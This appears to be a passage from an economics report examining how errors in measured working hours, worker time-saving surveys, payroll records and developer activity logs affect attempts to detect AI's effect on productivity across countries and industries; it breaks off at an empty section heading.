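Britain is a test case because it was one of the ten countries, and the ONS's own component estimates later nearly doubled its measured growth in output per hour for 2009–2019. Much of the drift behind that revision had presumably already happened when Ward and colleagues looked for it.

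They could have missed it for two reasons. "No systematic bias" describes a group of countries, so one country could still have a large error if the others' errors are small or have the opposite sign. More worryingly, the two methods they compared both rely on what people report to the labour force survey. The recount starts from usual hours, and the direct method uses the actual hours reported by the same people. If respondents overstate both by a growing margin, both estimates grow too fast and their growth rates still agree. The ONS scaled usual hours to what employers reported, so it had an independent source to check them against.

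The agreement on growth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that adjusting for absences and overtime made little difference to growth, on average, before 2018, but it can't show that people's answers were equally accurate from year to year.

The OECD's corrected series can't reveal a later drift in how people report their hours either. As Ahmad describes the procedure, the OECD uses the recount to set the level of hours in 2016, then extends the series backwards and forwards with national growth rates, so that its growth figures match each country's own. The corrected Swedish figure for 2024 therefore combines a correction for 2016 with eight years of official Swedish growth. If Swedes began to report their hours differently in 2023, the OECD's series would contain the same error as Sweden's.

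#### What could make the error drift

AI itself could create a misleading productivity gap between countries, because national methods of measuring hours respond differently when people finish work early. Suppose AI shortens the working time of salaried staff in two countries, cutting total hours in each by 1% over five years with no change in output. Statisticians in one country calculate hours from contracts, which stay the same, so they record no change. Those in the other ask workers directly, and the workers report half of the reduction. Measured output per hour then grows by 0.1% a year in the second country and not at all in the first. An economist would conclude that AI works better in the second country, although it saved the same amount of time in both.

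Remote work can make it harder to tell when the working day ends, so people may report their contractual hours when an interviewer asks how long they worked. It also lets people work for firms abroad. A designer who lives in Bratislava and works from home for a firm in Vienna adds to Austrian GDP, but Austria's labour force survey never interviews her. As jobs like hers become more common, Austrian figures will overstate productivity growth unless statisticians add the missing hours. Slovak figures will understate it if they include her hours, because her output isn't in Slovak GDP.

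Falling response rates can push the figures up or down, as they did in Britain. A change in how a labour force survey collects answers can do the same. The European Commission listed such changes among the recent challenges for national statisticians when it sent them a questionnaire in 2023.

Errors in reported hours tend to average out across 30 countries if they are unrelated to AI, but errors caused by changing working habits might not, since those habits are likely to change quickly in countries where AI spreads quickly. A regression of productivity growth on AI adoption would then count part of the reporting error as an effect of AI, or miss part of the real effect.

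### What each country can supply

The reliability of a country's figure depends on the source of its hours data. The table gives examples from some countries, combining the sources listed in OECD (2021) with the methods that national statisticians describe.

| Source of hours | Countries | What could go wrong in a comparison of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Component estimates | Netherlands, United States, and the United Kingdom since November 2026 | Salaried staff finish early on unchanged contracts |
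| Survey of a fixed week each month, adjusted for holidays | Australia, Canada | Holidays fall inside the survey week in one year and outside it in the next |
| Direct estimates with little or no adjustment in 2018 | Austria, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Sweden | The accuracy of people's answers changes |
| Labour market statistics outside the national accounts | Chile, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, Turkey | Hours and GDP may cover different workers |
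| Headcount only | Many Asian economies | Shorter hours don't register |

Most countries mix sources, so the categories are less distinct in practice. For 24 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, the OECD uses the hours figures from the national accounts without replacing them.

Hours data from Australia and Canada need a holiday adjustment because the surveys cover only 12 weeks of the year, or 60 ordinary working days. A public holiday on one of those days lowers the unadjusted average by a sixtieth, or 1.7%, although one day is only about 0.4% of a working year. If the same holiday falls outside the survey week the next year, hours appear to recover. Statisticians correct for this, and because the timing of holidays varies from year to year, any remaining error is more likely to be noise than drift. That error is therefore less harmful to long-run comparisons than a slow change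 in how people answer the surveys.

#### Countries with only a headcount

*Towards improved and comparable productivity statistics* (2021), a joint report by the OECD and the Asian Productivity Organization (APO), found that many of APO's 21 member economies could compile only basic national measures such as output per employee. It called the resulting picture of productivity growth "skewed and imprecise". Many of these economies have large informal sectors and a lot of self-employment, so someone who sells food for ten hours a week may count the same as a factory worker who works sixty.

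Some of the largest emerging economies are also missing from the OECD's hours data. Of the organisation's five "key partners" outside its membership (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa), only South Africa was on its 2021 list of countries with annual hours. Some information exists for the other four, including household surveys in Brazil and India that ask about working time, but the OECD did not have a long annual series for them that it could compare with GDP.

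Two international databases have broader coverage. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, publishes modelled estimates that fill the gaps between national surveys. The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes productivity figures for many countries in its Total Economy Database, though more of these countries have figures for output per worker than for output per hour.

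These databases are useful for rough comparisons of how long people work, but poorly suited to detecting the effects of AI. Their models estimate hours for missing years from other years, other countries or the usual relationship between hours and income. If Indonesian office workers went home earlier because of AI and no survey recorded it, the estimates would not reflect the change. Measured output per hour would then change at the same rate as output per worker, apart from any change in hours the model assumes.

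### Denmark and the United States, per hour and per worker

Denmark produces more than the United States per hour worked but less per worker, because Danes work fewer hours. According to the OECD, GDP per hour worked in 2024, adjusted for price differences, was $92.20 in Denmark and $84.10 in the United States, a Danish lead of about 10%. The average Danish worker worked fewer than 1,400 hours in 2023, and the average American about 1,800. Multiplying output per hour by hours worked gives less than about $129,000 per worker in Denmark and about $151,000 in the United States, which is at least 17% more.

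If AI saved 2% of working time in both the United States and Denmark, Americans might use the saved time to produce more while Danes went home earlier. Output per hour could then rise equally in both countries, but output per worker would rise only in the United States. Someone with only headcounts would miss the Danish productivity gain.

Output per worker is still a useful check. If a country's output per hour grows but its output per worker does not, either working time has fallen or the hours data are flawed. Other evidence of shorter hours, such as time diaries or changes in contracts, can help show which.

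### How large the differences between countries are

Any effect of AI has to be detected among productivity growth rates that vary widely between countries. Output per hour across the OECD grew by 1.2% in 2024, twice the rate of 2023, but the OECD puts growth in the median country at only 0.4%. The average is higher because it weights countries by hours worked, and the United States accounts for a quarter of the total. Output per hour rose by 5.1% in Poland and fell by 2.9% in Romania.

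| Growth in output per hour | 2024 | 2025, early estimates |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| European Union | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Japan | −1.3% | about 1.3% |
| Korea | 1.8% | about 1.8% |

Japan's growth rate rose by 2.6 percentage points in one year. The EU's had already risen by more than one percentage point in 2024, from −0.9% in 2023 (OECD, 2026).

OECD economists forecast that AI will add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 countries over ten years. Even if one country were at the top of that range and another at the bottom, their growth rates would differ by only 1.1 points because of AI.

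Detecting a gap of that size between two countries can take longer than detecting a rise in one, because both series are noisy. The wait for a one-point rise in a single country is about 18 years. If two countries' series are equally noisy and their noise is unrelated, the difference has twice the variance of either series, and the wait doubles to about 35 years. Shocks that countries share, such as energy prices and pandemics, partly cancel in the difference. If the correlation between the two series is one half, the wait is again about 18 years.

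The Japanese and Korean figures for 2025 have a separate problem, which is that the OECD estimated them before full data were available. In *Towards more timely measures of labour productivity growth*, OECD economists describe nowcasts for 40 countries, which use faster data and machine learning to estimate productivity growth before official figures are published. Their errors were about 35% smaller on average than those of a simple model that uses only past growth. But a nowcasting model relies on past relationships between productivity and other indicators. If AI changes those relationships, the model will miss the change until official data arrive, so a nowcast is weak evidence for or against an AI effect.

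Output figures can also be misleading. Danish productivity grew by 3% in 2024, helped by a surge in pharmaceuticals from a new class of diabetes and obesity drugs. Multinational companies record large profits and hold valuable patents in Ireland. The Irish statistical office's adjusted measure of national income, which excludes much of this, was only 57% of GDP in 2024. Ireland also had the strongest productivity growth in the OECD's early estimates for 2025. Economists who find that productivity grew faster in countries with more AI should check whether the result holds without Ireland and Denmark.

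### Which comparisons are safe

The safest comparison is between two periods in one country, in a series that uses the same method throughout, because differences in national definitions then don't matter. A second source that covers the same years, such as payroll hours, helps catch errors that change over time.

The next best option is to compare how much productivity growth has changed in two countries. This removes measurement errors that stay constant in each country, but it needs several years of data. The OECD figures imply that output per hour grew by about 1% a year in the United States in 2010–2019, and by 1.2% in the European Union. In 2024, American growth was about 1.2 percentage points above its 2010–2019 average and European growth was 1.0 points below, a difference of 2.2 points in favour of the United States. In 2025 the difference was 0.5 points. American firms did not lose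 most of their advantage in AI within a year, so most of the 2.2-point difference must have had other causes. One possible cause, noted by the OECD, is that several European countries kept employment steady while output was subdued, which temporarily lowers measured productivity.

The starting year affects comparisons of productivity growth across countries. In 2020, hours fell more sharply than output in a number of countries, so measured productivity jumped. A comparison that starts in 2020 will make growth since then look weaker in those countries than in countries without the jump.

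Small differences between countries' productivity levels are too uncertain to use. A 5% gap in output per hour is half the size of the correction the OECD made to British hours. It also depends on purchasing power parities, the conversion rates that adjust for price differences, and the OECD warns that the size of the transatlantic gap changes with the year from which statisticians take those prices. Measuring productivity growth within one country doesn't require a conversion rate.

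A series whose method changes partway through is even worse. If a statistical office removed a 10% overcount of hours from one year onward and left the earlier years alone, output per hour would jump by 10% that year. The ONS avoided this by recalculating its figures back to 1997, so the new British series is consistent over time. It can't be joined to older British figures, including those in international tables downloaded before the change. The OECD's figure of −0.7% for British productivity growth in 2024 is one of these older figures, since it comes from a publication that used data up to April 2026.

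Industry comparisons call for more caution than national ones. An earlier OECD paper, *Comparing labour productivity growth in the OECD area*, concluded that measurement problems had little effect on the overall pattern of growth but did affect the apparent role of particular sectors. For the ten countries whose hours it corrects, the OECD scales hours in every industry by the same percentage, according to Ahmad. If consultants overstate their hours more than factory workers do, the correction will be too small for consulting and too large for manufacturing. This limits comparisons of productivity levels between, for example, Swedish and Dutch professional services, an industry where AI adoption is high.

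Figures for AI use are also hard to compare across countries. The OECD puts adoption by American firms at around 78% in November 2025, but that figure weights firms by employment. The British figure of 46% for June 2026 counts all firms with at least ten employees equally. Large firms adopt AI more often, so weighting by employment raises the American number. Dividing each country's extra productivity growth by its adoption rate would therefore understate the effect of AI in the United States relative to Britain, even if both countries measured hours perfectly.

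## Time saved with AI: worker surveys and workplace records

National hours data can't show what people do with the time AI saves them. Economists have therefore surveyed workers and looked at payroll records and software developers' activity logs. Workers say that AI saves them time, yet their paid hours have barely changed, and developers at one software company seem to be working longer days, judging by their logs.

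### A Korean survey of time and output

Most surveys ask only how much time AI saves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, also asked what happened to output. The two Bank of Korea economists surveyed 5,512 Korean workers online between 19 May and 17 June 2025 and weighted the answers to match the workforce by occupation, age and gender.

Respondents gave their total weekly hours, then their hours of actual work without breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said how AI had changed the weekly time each one took, for example by saving 30 minutes a day. Finally, they rated their current output against a level of 100 before generative AI, so an answer of 120 meant 20% more output.

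People who had used AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. These users made up 37.4% of workers, so the saving averaged 1.4% across all workers, or a little over half an hour. About half of the users reported almost no change, while a small group reported cuts of more than 20%. A single task typically accounted for about 70% of a user's saving.

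Workers who saved more time did not report more output, and the correlation between the two was almost zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly kept the gain as on-the-job leisure, doing the same work with less time and effort. They argue that salaried people with fixed workloads have little reason to produce more. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after the economists allowed for differences in output.

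If they are right, Korea's productivity statistics will miss most of the gain, since idle time at work counts as hours worked.

### How good the evidence for on-the-job leisure is

AI can raise output even if the correlation between workers' reported time savings and output is near zero. Suppose AI makes two translators 10% more efficient. One translates the same number of pages in less time, and the other translates 10% more pages in the same hours. Their reported time savings and output are negatively correlated, although AI helped both equally and half of the gain became output. If the sample also includes a few workers whom AI doesn't help and a few who gain a lot, both saving time and producing more, the correlation can be near zero.

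This problem arises if people reported how much their total time on a task changed, as the example of 30 minutes a day suggests they did. The correlation is more informative if they reported the time needed for a fixed amount of work.

The increase in leisure measured by the survey also accounts for only part of the time saved. If users had stayed at work as long as before and spent all the saved time on leisure, a 3.8% cut in active time would have raised leisure's share of their time at work by more than 3 percentage points, unless they were already idle for over a fifth of the day. The share rose by 1.3 points. Users may have spent the rest of the saved time on other tasks or left work earlier. If they all left earlier, they spent about 2% less time at work, which a labour force survey could record.

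Another weakness is that respondents had to recall how long tasks took before they used AI. Random errors in the reported savings pull the estimated link between time saved and output towards zero. Suh and Oh's regression puts that link at 0.000 points of output for each point of time saved, with a standard error of 0.162, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.32. The upper end suggests that workers turn at most about a third of each extra point saved into output if the reports contain no random error, or about two-thirds if half of the variation in reported savings is random error.

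People's estimates of the time AI saves them can also be wrong in the same direction. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. But the misjudgement is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people to estimate their own time savings.

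Another odd result is that 36.1% of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI. Suh and Oh attribute this to inexperience, since 40.4% of this group said they were not yet used to the tools. If output did fall, these people were either struggling with AI or had moved their effort to other tasks, and in neither case were they producing the same output and taking the saved time as leisure. If it didn't fall, many people answered the output question incorrectly. The survey is reasonable evidence that workers took some of their saved time as leisure, but weak evidence that they took most of it that way.

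### American estimates since 2024

The longest series on time saved with AI comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of working-age adults in the United States about their jobs, run by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. It asks people who used generative AI for work in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives the first results, from November 2024. Users saved 5.4% of their work hours on average, or 1.4% of hours across all workers.

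The estimate for the same quarter is now 1.6%, partly because Bick, Blandin and Deming found a flaw in their questionnaire. It asked people whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it. In August 2025 they randomly gave some respondents a version that asked about use straight away. Measured awareness of the technology was 88.4% in that group, against 79.6% in the group with the old order. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they suggest that some people had denied knowing about it to avoid further questions. They reweighted the 2024 answers to match, which raised the estimated share of users by 5 to 6 percentage points.

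The saving has grown since then. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows it at 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025, 1.7% in the third and 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that it was still 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, when 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work each week and the technology assisted 6.3% of all work hours.

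The time saved per hour of AI use, calculated by dividing hours saved by hours assisted, was about 23 minutes in late 2024 and about 21 minutes in mid-2026, so the growth in time saved came from people using AI for more of their work. The lack of growth per hour of use is surprising because the models improved greatly in between. One possible reason is that respondents choose from brackets, the highest of which is "more than 4 hours". Someone who delegates a two-day job to an AI agent gives the same answer as someone who saves five hours, so the series will increasingly understate the savings of the heaviest users.

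The total is also small because most people use AI for only a few tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

The American figures are not directly comparable with the Korean ones. Suh and Oh asked how AI had changed the time people spent on their tasks, while Bick and colleagues asked how much longer last week's work would have taken without it. An employee who uses AI to produce more in the same 40 hours may report no time saved on the Korean survey but two or three hours on the American one.

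There is no good independent check on either question. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) notes that the official American time diaries are too coarse to show time spent on individual work tasks.

### From hours saved to productivity

Bick and colleagues turn the reported savings into an estimate of extra output. They treat each hour saved as if the worker had supplied an additional hour of labour, and weight it by her wage, since better-paid people presumably produce more per hour. The result is

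growth in output ≈ labour's share of costs × (sum of wage × hours saved) / (sum of wage × hours worked)

A hypothetical firm employs one analyst at $60 an hour and one cook at $20, each working 40 hours. AI saves the analyst two hours and the cook none. The time saved is 2.5% of all hours (2 out of 80), or 3.75% when hours are weighted by wages ($120 out of $3,200). With more labour and the same equipment, output rises by less than labour does, so the last step multiplies the 3.75% by labour's share of costs. If that share is 0.57, output rises by about 2.1%.

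In November 2024, the wage-weighted saving for the whole country was 2.1% of labour. Multiplying it by 0.57, Acemoglu's labour share for the kinds of work exposed to AI, gives a potential productivity gain of 1.2%.

They checked this against experiments. Their figures imply that workers are about 30% more productive in each hour they use AI, close to the 27% average from several randomised trials. The agreement is encouraging, but Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that such trials usually set narrow, well-defined tasks, prompt people to use AI and often train them. Ordinary workers may use it on less suitable tasks, so the similar figures could mean that workers overestimate the time they save.

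The result depends above all on the assumption that workers use all the time they save to produce more in the same job. If they are idle for half of that time, the gain is 0.6%, and if they are idle for all of it, there is no gain. Bick and colleagues warned in 2025 that workers might not use the time to produce more, since many were using AI without their employers' knowledge and so had no higher targets to meet.

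If workers use the time they save to work shorter days, measured output per hour can still rise, as long as the statistics record the shorter hours. The most important question is therefore how much of the saved time people spend idle at work.

The calculation includes the labour share because it holds equipment fixed. If firms eventually invest enough to keep equipment in line with the additional labour, the gain approaches the full 2.1%.

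Even on the favourable assumption, AI adds only about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth. Hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in about a year and a half, or 0.4 points a year, and the estimate assumes that each point is worth about as much output as in 2024. The addition to growth is three times what the Congressional Budget Office assumes, but with typical quarterly noise it would take almost 200 years of data to detect. The whole 2.2% is also smaller than the 2022 revision to the level of American hours.

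### Danish payrolls and executives' estimates

Payroll records don't rely on workers' memories. The best-known study that uses them is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They then compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who took up chatbots and those who did not, and between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and those whose employers did not.

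Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations they studied, and their estimates ruled out effects larger than 1%. So users can have taken at most about a third of the time saved as shorter paid hours.

The Danish records contain the hours that employers report when they pay people, so they can't rule out that workers on unchanged contracts finished early. They do show that by 2024 employers had not cut the paid hours of chatbot users or paid them noticeably more, but they don't reveal whether workers spent the time they saved idle or producing more. The lack of an effect on pay also suggests that wages would be slow to reflect a rise in productivity, because firms may keep the gain for years.

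In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%.

Official statistics could record the change in those forecasts well, because most of it comes from fewer jobs and more sales, which statisticians count with little reliance on anyone's memory of last week's hours. However, 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year, which would take decades to stand out in the national figures. Executives may also misjudge the past effect, since a manager who doesn't know that her staff finish early will report no change in productivity.

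### What a software company's logs recorded

Activity logs reflect what people do all day more closely than surveys do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

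*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper compares each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same month, and attributes a roughly 1.5-fold increase to adopting and using AI tools. This method cannot determine how much of the remaining increase, which reached everyone at once, was also due to AI.

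The developers also seemed to work more. Using the times at which people opened pull requests, submitted code and wrote reviews, He and colleagues estimate that:

- the time between a developer's first and last activity of the day, 4.7 hours before the target, grew by about 40 minutes after adoption
- the number of days with any activity rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month
- the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%

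They warn that these measures overstate any change in working time, because each additional pull request leaves another timestamp. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If a developer leaves *n* traces at random moments in an eight-hour day, the expected time between the first and the last is

8 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) hours

With four traces, the measured day is 4.8 hours, close to the company's starting point, and with five it is 5.3 hours. One more trace a day lengthens the measured day by about half an hour, even if the developer arrives and leaves at the same times as before. Pull requests alone rose from 1.4 to 2.5 per active day, so this effect could account for most or all of the 40 minutes.

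The rise in evening and weekend activity is harder to dismiss, because more logged activity during normal hours would not increase the share outside them. The rise also doesn't seem to come from AI agents submitting code overnight. He and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only pull requests opened and reviews written, which agents don't author. Developers probably did some more work outside normal hours, though we can't tell from the logs whether they worked less at other times.

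If the extra 40 minutes a day were real, they would add up to ten hours over 15 days in a month, or about 6% of a full-time job. If American developers did not report this time in the household survey, their measured output per hour would be about 6% too high. A study of the same company based on payroll records, like the Danish research, would find no change in hours.

At April 2026 levels of use, added days of work account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests, and more pull requests per active day account for the rest. Some of the daily increase could come from people working harder during the same hours. Hours data can't separate this from better technology, since both raise output per hour.

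Pull requests also differ greatly from the output that productivity statistics measure. The changes could be worth little, although they became larger on average and a larger share were new features and bug fixes. They add to measured output when customers pay more for the product. Statisticians value software that a firm writes for its own use mainly by what it costs to write, so writing twice as much with the same staff may add very little to GDP.

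### Work that moves to someone else

A developer who writes code faster creates more work for whoever checks it. At the software company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by having AI do reviews. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Even so, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author.

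A survey that asks AI users how much time they save will count the time authors save but may miss the extra hours reviewers spend. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Queue & AI*. In their model, AI produces a draft in almost no time, a person spends time checking it, and some errors get through and create extra work later.

Suppose a claims office needs 60 minutes to handle a case without AI. Checking an AI draft takes 20 minutes, but 15% of cases contain an error that the checker misses and that takes three hours to correct. The average time per case is then 20 + 0.15 × 180 = 47 minutes. The checker would report saving 40 minutes per case, but the office saves an average of only 13.

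Customers may even wait longer. If cases arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour and each takes a time *T*, the average wait before anyone starts on a case is

*W* = λ × E[*T*²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[*T*]))

where E means the average. Because *T* is squared, a few very long cases matter more than many short ones. With one case every two hours, the average wait rises from 30 minutes to 43, although the average case takes less work.

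Bartolucci and Vivo's argument is theoretical, and the numbers here are invented. Still, the mechanism gives hours statistics an advantage over surveys of AI users. A labour force survey covers both the person who checks the drafts and the person who corrects the errors, so in principle it records the net saving of 13 minutes.

### The same week in different records

Different sources can all be right about the same person. For example, a developer with a 40-hour contract might have worked 42 hours a week before using AI, which now lets her finish the same work in 38. She spends two of the four saved hours writing extra features and one idle at her desk, and goes home an hour early on Friday. At nine on Tuesday evening, she approves a colleague's code from her phone, which takes no noticeable time.

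| Source | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of time saved | – | 4 hours saved |
| Employer's payroll | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Labour force survey, if she answers accurately | 42 hours | 41 hours |
| Labour force survey, if she answers out of habit | 42 hours | 42 hours |
| Activity log, average time from first to last trace | 6 hours a day | 7 hours a day |

Her logged week is longer because her traces normally run from ten until four but run until nine on Tuesday. The five additional hours raise her daily average by one hour.

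She now does her old work 10.5% faster and produces 5.3% more in total. Output per hour paid rises by 5.3%. Output per hour worked rises by 7.8% if she reports the shorter Friday and by 5.3% if she doesn't.

Surveys of time saved are the best guide to how widely people across an economy find AI useful, but they probably overstate the net saving, because users tend to overestimate their own gains and don't count the work they pass on to others. The surveys also limit how much time the heaviest users can report saving, which lowers the estimate. Payroll records are much better evidence on paid hours, and Danish records show little or no fall in those hours up to 2024. If that is still true, most of any effect of AI on measured productivity will have to come from higher output.

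## Looking for AI in national and industry productivity data

The United States is the obvious place to look for a national effect of AI on productivity, because productivity growth there has clearly picked up. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and 2.3% a year from then until the third quarter of 2026. In the later period, output grew 2.7% a year and hours only 0.4%. Because of the extra 0.8 points a year, output per hour is now more than 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But the 2010s were the unusual period, since 2.3% is almost the same as the average since 1947 (2.2%).

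### The pickup began before ChatGPT

Syverson, in his Economic Innovation Group piece, dates the faster productivity growth to the middle of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced most people to generative AI, that November. He thinks the timing counts against AI as the sole initial cause, because AI investment was still very small relative to the economy. The recovery from the pandemic fits the dates better, since people were then changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates.

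The longer record supports Syverson. If output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019 and about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, it must have grown about as fast between late 2019 and mid-2022, when hardly anyone used generative AI at work. Revisions since he wrote have moved some growth into the later years, but growth in the earlier years is still about 2% a year.

AI could have contributed to the productivity acceleration later. Syverson notes that by 2025 spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to see in national investment figures, and that firms were adopting AI faster. In his view, the longer the acceleration lasts, the more plausible it is that AI is an important cause.

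Estimates of AI's share of the recent pickup in productivity growth are small so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, that AI's effect on national productivity is small and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is more optimistic about the future and expects growth of around 2.5% a year. But 冯 (2026) quotes him in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, as saying that AI may have added only about 0.5 points in total since 2019. Furman puts average growth since then at 2.1%. This implies that output per hour is about 4% above its old path, so AI would account for about an eighth of the gain.

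The Economist article that The Nightly reprinted gives a higher estimate for a single year, 0.25 to 0.5 points of extra productivity growth. The share of work hours that involve generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Multiplying that rise by efficiency gains of 15–30% gives 0.24 to 0.48 points, which matches the estimate. The Economist calls this almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. The share of hours had reached only 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, so the same calculation for the next year gives 0.1 to 0.2 points, unless AI had become more useful per hour.

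### Did the sectors that use AI speed up most?

Syverson also measured each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its average annual productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. A sector with 4% growth and 5% of hours contributes 0.2 points, and so does one with 1% growth and 20% of hours. He then compared the change in each sector's contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the share of its firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment. The figures on AI use come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks.

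Sectors that used more AI tended to have larger increases in productivity growth, but the correlation is too weak to rule out chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity growth rose a lot despite little reported AI use. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson rightly presents this second result with a warning, because dropping the worst-fitting case makes almost any theory fit the data better.

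There are also reasons to keep retail. The Economist points out that much of America's productivity revival in the 1990s came from shops that used computers to reorganise logistics and stock control. A retailer today might buy stock-control software that uses machine learning and tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI. If many retailers do this, retail could be evidence for an effect of AI rather than against it.

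Weighting sectors by size can also hide large gains in small sectors. If AI raised growth by five points in a sector with 2% of all hours, the sector's contribution would rise by 0.1 points. One extra point of growth from any cause in a sector with 10% of hours would add as much. AI could therefore greatly help the firms that use it and still be nearly invisible in Syverson's chart, which is better for identifying where the national pickup came from than for detecting AI's effects.

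*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed article, makes both kinds of comparison using quarterly industry data up to mid-2025. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, and differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the differences in growth. They accounted for only 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported less AI use.

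AI can't be the whole cause of the stronger result. On their fitted line, productivity grows about two points a year faster in an industry where the share of firms using AI is 10 percentage points higher. Goldschlag reports in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, also for the Economic Innovation Group, that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. If this relationship were causal, an average share of 7% would have added 1.4 points a year to national productivity growth. That would account for the entire increase in their data, from 1.2% a year in the 2010s to 2.5%, even though part of that increase began before ChatGPT.

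More likely, firms in fast-growing industries adopted AI first. Information, professional services, retail and real estate contributed most to growth after 2022, but they also led in the 2010s. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution and found that the lowest-ranked ones, which make up 64% of the economy, together added nothing. They note that such concentration would be normal early in the spread of a new technology.

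### The case for labour hoarding

Luck, writing for CSIS, rejects AI as the main explanation for the pickup in productivity growth. By his figures, growth in output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% after 2022. Output growth hardly changed between the two periods, while annual growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. He calculates that this slowdown is large enough to account for the whole measured pickup in total factor productivity.

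That calculation doesn't show why hours slowed. If output grows as before and labour grows more slowly, measured total factor productivity rises, whether firms are shedding spare staff or using labour-saving technology. Luck's case therefore depends on which industries cut back on labour.

He took six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of which draws on about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. None of the six predicted which industries' hours growth slowed after 2022 or where productivity sped up through 2024. He then measured how far each industry had held on to workers through 2021. This did predict the slowdown in hours, even when he put it in the same regression as each AI measure. He concludes that firms kept too many people during the pandemic and have since been correcting this, so the productivity gains may not last.

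Luck's explanation requires firms to have had about 3% more labour than they needed in 2022, enough to add 1.1 points a year to productivity growth for three years. Output per hour should then have been unusually low, but Çakır Melek and Miller found it above its pre-pandemic trend. The underlying trend may already have risen, or firms may have had less surplus labour than Luck's explanation requires.

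Errors in measured hours could also explain part of Luck's key result. Suppose the statistics overstate an industry's hours by 2% in 2021, and the error is gone by 2024. The industry will seem to have hoarded labour in 2021, and its measured growth in hours will then be about 0.7 percentage points a year too low. Luck probably uses the same hours series to measure both hoarding and the slowdown. If so, such errors would create the pattern he found even without any hoarding.

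The latest data also fit this explanation less well. Luck contrasts the present with the late 1990s, when output grew about 5% a year compared with a norm of 3%, and says that hours are now falling. But in the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours rose 0.2% and output rose 2.6%. In the third quarter, hours were flat and output grew at an annual rate of 4.9%. One strong quarter is weak evidence, and output growth over the year is still far below the pace of the late 1990s. But if productivity were rising only because firms were releasing spare workers, productivity growth should be fading by now, but it was 2.4% over the past year.

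### Industry tests that do find a link

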